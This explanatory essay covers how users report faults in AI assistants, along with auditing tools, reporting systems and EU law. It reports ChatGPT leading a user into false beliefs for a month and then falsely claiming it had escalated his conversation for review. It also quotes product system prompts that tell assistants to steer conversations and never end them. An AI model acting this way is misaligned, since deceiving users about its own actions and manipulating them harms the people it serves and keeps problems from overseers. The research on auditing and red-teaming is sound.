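A user who notices a serious fault in an assistant may fail to reach anyone who can fix it. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

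When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for review, and a few hours later said it had submitted several critical flags. Both statements were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. When he asked the team to pass his report to OpenAI's safety or legal staff, he received a general message about false answers that advised him to give bad ones a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and again nobody responded to the details.

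Brooks had a complete record and a specific complaint, so the failure was in the reporting channel. His case can't show how often this happens, but in interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions similarly said that platforms had responded to their reports of harm with deflection, blame or silence.

### What has to happen to a report

For a complaint to change a system, it usually has to pass through six steps:

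- Capture: the user saves what happened, along with the date, the model and the settings.
- Reproduction: somebody makes the fault happen again.
- Grouping: somebody brings together reports of the same fault.
- Triage: staff decide how urgent the fault is and who should handle it.
- Reply: the company tells the user what it found.
- Publication: the company or an outside body publishes the finding, so that others can check the repair.

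Brooks completed the first step himself, and his complaint stopped at triage. Most complaints about assistants contain much less information than his did.

### Saving enough to investigate

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer but not what she wanted from it. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects the missing information. After talking to ChatGPT, the user describes the conversation, says what she was trying to do and how it went, rates her satisfaction from 1 to 5, and pastes a link to the transcript.

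In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports, 194 of which the researchers could analyse. The average satisfaction rating was 4.19, but in 45 of the conversations (23%) the students indicated they had not achieved their goal. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. A developer who saw only the rating would have counted the conversation as a success and missed the inaccuracies.

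Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest could therefore be counting people who are struggling to get a usable answer.

The students chose which conversations to report, so 23% is not ChatGPT's general failure rate. The researchers counted a failure only when the student signalled one, so flattery the student believed would count as a success. They also asked students not to submit sensitive or private conversations, which protected the students but would have excluded a conversation like Brooks's.

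Once a developer has the transcript, she still has to reproduce the fault, and an assistant's answers vary. Suppose the fault appears in 10% of answers to a question. If she asks the question three times, she has a 73% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would have to ask it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. She can estimate how many attempts she needs if the user reports that the fault appeared in 4 of 40 new conversations, but not if the user sends only a single screenshot.

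Developers also need to know which version of the model the user had, how she accessed it and where she was. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found that most asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Users may not know the version, especially if the company switches models mid-conversation, as OpenAI did in 2025.

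*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends a form with preset options for harmful or biased answers, a large box for comments, and a separate route for particularly serious problems. It advises asking for screenshots only if the preset options, the comments and the company's own record of the session are not enough. Leaving out screenshots saves users effort, but it leaves the only good evidence with the company. A user who may want to show her case to a journalist or regulator is better off keeping her own copy of the session.

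Feeds are harder to save because they change with each visit. In *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, Wu and Xian (2024) proposed MapMyFeed, a browser extension that would record what a user sees and does while she tests a feed. It would also prompt her to say what she is testing and let her compare her results with other people's. Wu and Xian had not yet tested it with users.

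### Auditing a whole system from 20 ratings

Some faults become clear only across thousands of decisions, more than one person can check. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this problem, IndieLabel, and tests it on Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is.

The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel then predicts how she would rate thousands of others, using ratings from the people who labelled Perspective's training data. If her ratings resemble those of certain earlier raters, it predicts that she will agree with them about other comments. Shopping sites use the same method, called collaborative filtering, to guess what a customer will like. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the prediction takes about 30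 seconds.

Next, the user chooses a topic, and a chart shows where Perspective's scores differ from her predicted ratings. She reads the comments on which the two differ, selects examples and explains in a report why Perspective is wrong. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate, for example, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

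IndieLabel addresses a weakness of the informal tests in Section 3, where people shared striking examples and left out the rest. Its chart covers a whole collection of comments, so the user can see how common a disagreement is. But the chart depends on predictions made from only 20 ratings. The user can catch a wrong prediction when she reads the comment, but if an error hides a real disagreement, she will never notice the comment.

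Users also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable. The tool can show a developer this disagreement but can't settle it.

Lam suggests that the method could work for software that ranks feeds. Applying it to assistants would be harder, because Perspective gives each comment a single score, whereas an assistant writes a new answer each time. To predict which answers a particular user would find flattering, researchers would first need many people's ratings of many answers.

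### Reading the instructions behind an assistant

Users can usually only guess what a company has told its assistant to do. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from six public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. It looked for instructions that protect users and instructions that work against them in eight areas, including privacy, truthfulness and manipulation.

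A language model first proposed labels for the instructions. Six trained annotators then checked its proposals, and three experts reviewed what was left. All three had to agree before an instruction counted as problematic, because a wrong label could damage a product's reputation.

The final set had 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but 34 (39%) also had at least one problematic one. One product's prompt included an instruction to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". Another's included an instruction to "never end or suggest ending the conversation", which the experts classed as borderline. A user who suspected the second product of trying to keep her talking would have been right, and the prompt would show that this was intentional.

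The counts are less informative than the examples. Between 2024 and late 2025, the average number of protective instructions per prompt rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so protective instructions became less frequent relative to length. Anthropic's products had the most protective instructions on average, and Anthropic's Claude proposed the labels, though people reviewed them. Leaked prompts can also be incomplete or out of date, but Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing copies from different collections.

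Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review a product's prompts before its release and publish whether the product passes. Companies could keep the prompts confidential, and users would no longer depend on leaks.

### When a model helps with the audit

Other researchers have used AI to help people look for faults. This can speed up the search, but it can also make it harder to tell whether a report reflects the person's judgement or the AI's.

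*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing image generators. The tool arranges the contents of many generated images in a branching diagram, where "doctor", for example, has branches for clothing and gender. A language model suggests what to check next. Twenty-four people with auditing experience each tried three versions of the tool. They rated their own performance higher and examined the images against more criteria with the full version than with a plain one.

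However, the AI that labelled the images made mistakes. Many participants noticed, but only about half of them tried to correct the errors, and many trusted wrong results. Everyone also used the plain version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divided the work further. They asked 71 students to make an AI shopping assistant misbehave, giving them 12 minutes with each of two versions of an auditing tool. In one version, the students worked alone. In the other, one AI agent suggested messages to send, another looked for faults in the replies and a third drafted the report.

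| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a student's attempts that succeeded | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Average number of attack strategies a student tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate more than tripled, but the students decided what counted as a success after seeing the AI's assessment, and no independent expert checked their decisions. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in their judgement rather than better attacks.

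The students rejected many of the AI's findings. It reported a fault in 275 of 310 attempts, but they counted only 51 as successes. Yet their fault category matched the AI's in 264 of the 275 cases, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. One student said they hadn't thought much about the reports when working with AI. A developer who reads 150 such reports may think many people agree, when those people have mostly accepted one model's output.

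Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. The practitioners wanted to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair, to check that the attack no longer worked. This would let developers keep a user's discovery as a permanent test, provided the user's report recorded every message and the model version.

### From many complaints to a pattern

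A developer who receives thousands of reports has to decide which describe the same fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people report individual experiences with a particular product, and the organisers combine the reports over time and agree to act when the combined reports show a certain pattern.

Dai and colleagues modeled their proposal on the system that American health agencies use to monitor vaccines. One patient's illness after a vaccination proves little, but the agencies investigate if a particular illness appears more often than usual. For ChatGPT, the agreed response to widespread and dangerous flattery might be to restore the previous version. Dai and colleagues knew of no AI system in mainstream use that had all three parts.

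They argue that social media is a poor substitute, because a fault that affects a small group and doesn't make an amusing post could do more harm than GPT-4o's flattery yet get no attention.

Comparing groups of complaints requires the number of conversations behind each group. Suppose an old model produces 200 complaints about flattery in 10 million conversations, and its replacement produces 450 in 30 million. Complaints have more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from 20 per million conversations to 15. Outsiders who count forum posts can easily reach the wrong conclusion, because only the company knows how many conversations there were.

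A reporting system also has to handle reports meant to mislead the developer. A rival's supporters could send thousands of identical complaints, and users who miss an older model could report its replacement as dangerous. The developer can group copied messages and count each group once, as Ibrahim and Girmay did with repeated view counts from the same TikTok account. But honest users also copy one another's wording, so discarding the copies would be a mistake.

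Trying to reproduce the fault is a better defence against false reports, because the number of reports doesn't affect how the model behaves when tested. This works less well for faults that depend on a user's long history with the assistant. Requiring people to identify themselves would deter some false reports, but it would also deter people who are afraid or embarrassed. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow anonymous reports.

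### Whose ratings of harm count?

Triage usually involves judging how serious a fault is, and people's judgements differ. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, showed 2,197 people examples of image search results, some of which earlier research had identified as biased. People from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate the examples as severely harmful. Belonging to a marginalised race did not have a similar effect. Experience of discrimination and having friends or family from marginalised groups also affected the ratings.

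The study measured how harmful people thought the results were, so it can't show which group judged them correctly. But it shows that a severity score depends partly on who gives it. Suppose 95 people rate a fault 1 out of 10 and the five people it affects rate it 9. The average is 1.4, and a developer who sorts faults by average severity would put this one near the bottom.

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in auditing AI. One explained that in ordinary paid labelling work, a team would discard the answers of someone who kept contradicting everyone else. But in an audit, that person may be the only one who can see the fault.

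### What stops companies from using the evidence

All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues, but users' reports often consist of explanations. When one practitioner answered a question about percentages with a complex story, a product manager called the answer "distracting and counterproductive". Users' own words could also help, and five practitioners had collected them partly to convince colleagues that a problem was worth fixing.

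The practitioners also had trouble finding the right people. One team auditing image search tried to list the relevant combinations of identities and found far too many. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts, so they struggled to reach communities that nobody on their team knew. Detailed instructions helped people test a system, but several practitioners worried that these would steer users towards faults the company already had in mind.

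Some obstacles came from the companies' own interests. Eight practitioners said companies would respond to some users before others. One called this "yelling power" and said their business team would put researchers from a major institute ahead of a single community college user with the same concern. Six practitioners feared bad publicity. One of them described users who searched for the worst output they could find and made it into a story for social media instead of reporting it.

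Going public can be reasonable for users, because publicity seems to make a response more likely and private reports like Brooks's can have no effect. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which a researcher reports a weakness privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it, and publishes if the company misses the deadline. This gives the company time to investigate and still lets the user put pressure on it.

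The practitioners in this study were keen to involve users, and most worked at large companies. Reports probably face more obstacles at companies where nobody is interested in them.

### Unpaid work and private conversations

All 12 practitioners said they paid the users they recruited. Open-ended work was harder to price, and one practitioner asked whether a company should pay people for chatting or for coming up with theories. People who post about a fault on their own initiative usually get nothing, although a company may save a great deal by learning about it early.

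Research projects don't always pay much either. The MonitrLLM students entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, or about $1.46 per report submitted. Deng and colleagues also note that the people best placed to recognise a harm are often members of marginalised groups, who already face more of these harms. Asking them to search for more adds to that burden.

Sharing conversations with an assistant as evidence can also expose private details, such as a diagnosis, a quarrel with a partner or somebody else's photograph, even if the user's name is removed. MonitrLLM identified each participant by a random code and let them view or delete their reports at any time, but deleting a report may not help if other people have already copied the conversation.

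Researchers try to collect such evidence with consent through data donation. People give them copies of their own feeds, chats or account records, and the researchers combine them. Ojewale and colleagues describe ShareLM, a tool that lets people review their conversations with assistants before contributing them. The combined data cover ordinary use as well as complaints, so researchers can estimate how often a fault occurs among the donors. But people who donate differ from people who don't, particularly when donating takes effort, so the estimate may be wrong for everyone else.

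Donated data also gives outsiders a source that the company does not control. Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, argues that auditors who depend on a platform's own information can't fully escape its conflict of interest. With donated data, they could, for example, compare a platform's stated rules for removing posts with users' records of what it removed. Users' records also have gaps, since users can't donate posts that the platform never showed them. The two sources are most useful together, because auditors can use each to find omissions in the other.

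### Sending one report to several places

The same fault can affect assistants from several companies, yet the person who finds it usually has to report it to each company. Longpre and colleagues found that the existing reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Even experienced researchers often didn't know where to send a report.

FLARE-AI is a free tool that produces one standard report and can send it to several developers, security organisations and public databases. Its first questions classify the problem, and the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. Users can also download the report and send it where they choose. The form gives special guidance for material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images, because attaching the evidence could be a crime.

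Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advised on the form's design. The people reporting faults wanted a short form, while the organisations receiving the reports wanted enough detail to investigate. None of the groups consulted was made up of ordinary users, so it is uncertain whether someone in Brooks's position would find the form or manage to complete it.

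*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system in which organisations subscribe to reports on chosen subjects. Meta could receive every report about a particular Llama model, for example, and a government agency every report about cybersecurity. The paper also recommends legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, since a company might otherwise punish them for the tests that uncovered a fault.

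Such tools help to capture, group and publish evidence, but a developer can ignore even a perfectly organised report. Users have to look to the law for a duty to respond.

### What European law offers a user who complains

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users several rights against online platforms, all of which apply in December 2026. Users have a right to reasons for a restriction. Except on small platforms, they also have at least six months to complain through a free internal system, and the platform may not leave the decision entirely to software. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform, or to court, as Danny Mekić did against X. They can also complain to the national regulator.

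These rights suit someone who suspects suppression, because she can challenge the platform's decision. They are less useful to someone who thinks a feed is steering her, because she has no single decision to appeal. She can still tell the regulator if she believes the platform has broken another duty, such as the duty to explain the main criteria its recommender uses. The Act also requires the largest platforms to give data to approved researchers, who may be able to test suspicions that users can't test themselves.

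The law was written mainly for services that carry other people's content, so it fits an assistant's own answers poorly. The EU's AI Act is more relevant. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Under the Act's timetable, since August 2, 2026, people have been able to complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken its rules.

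A complaint about manipulation would be hard to prove under this ban because the ban, like the definition from Susser and colleagues, depends partly on purpose. Flattery that a model learned by accident might not qualify. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not guarantee the user a ruling on her own case.

Other parts of the AI Act will not help most users yet. Longpre and colleagues cite its requirement to report serious incidents as a sign that governments are starting to make reporting compulsory. That requirement covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

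Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health, to the European Commission's AI Office. An assistant's praise for a bad business plan would not normally count as a serious incident. Even when a problem does count, this duty does not require the company to answer the user who reported it.
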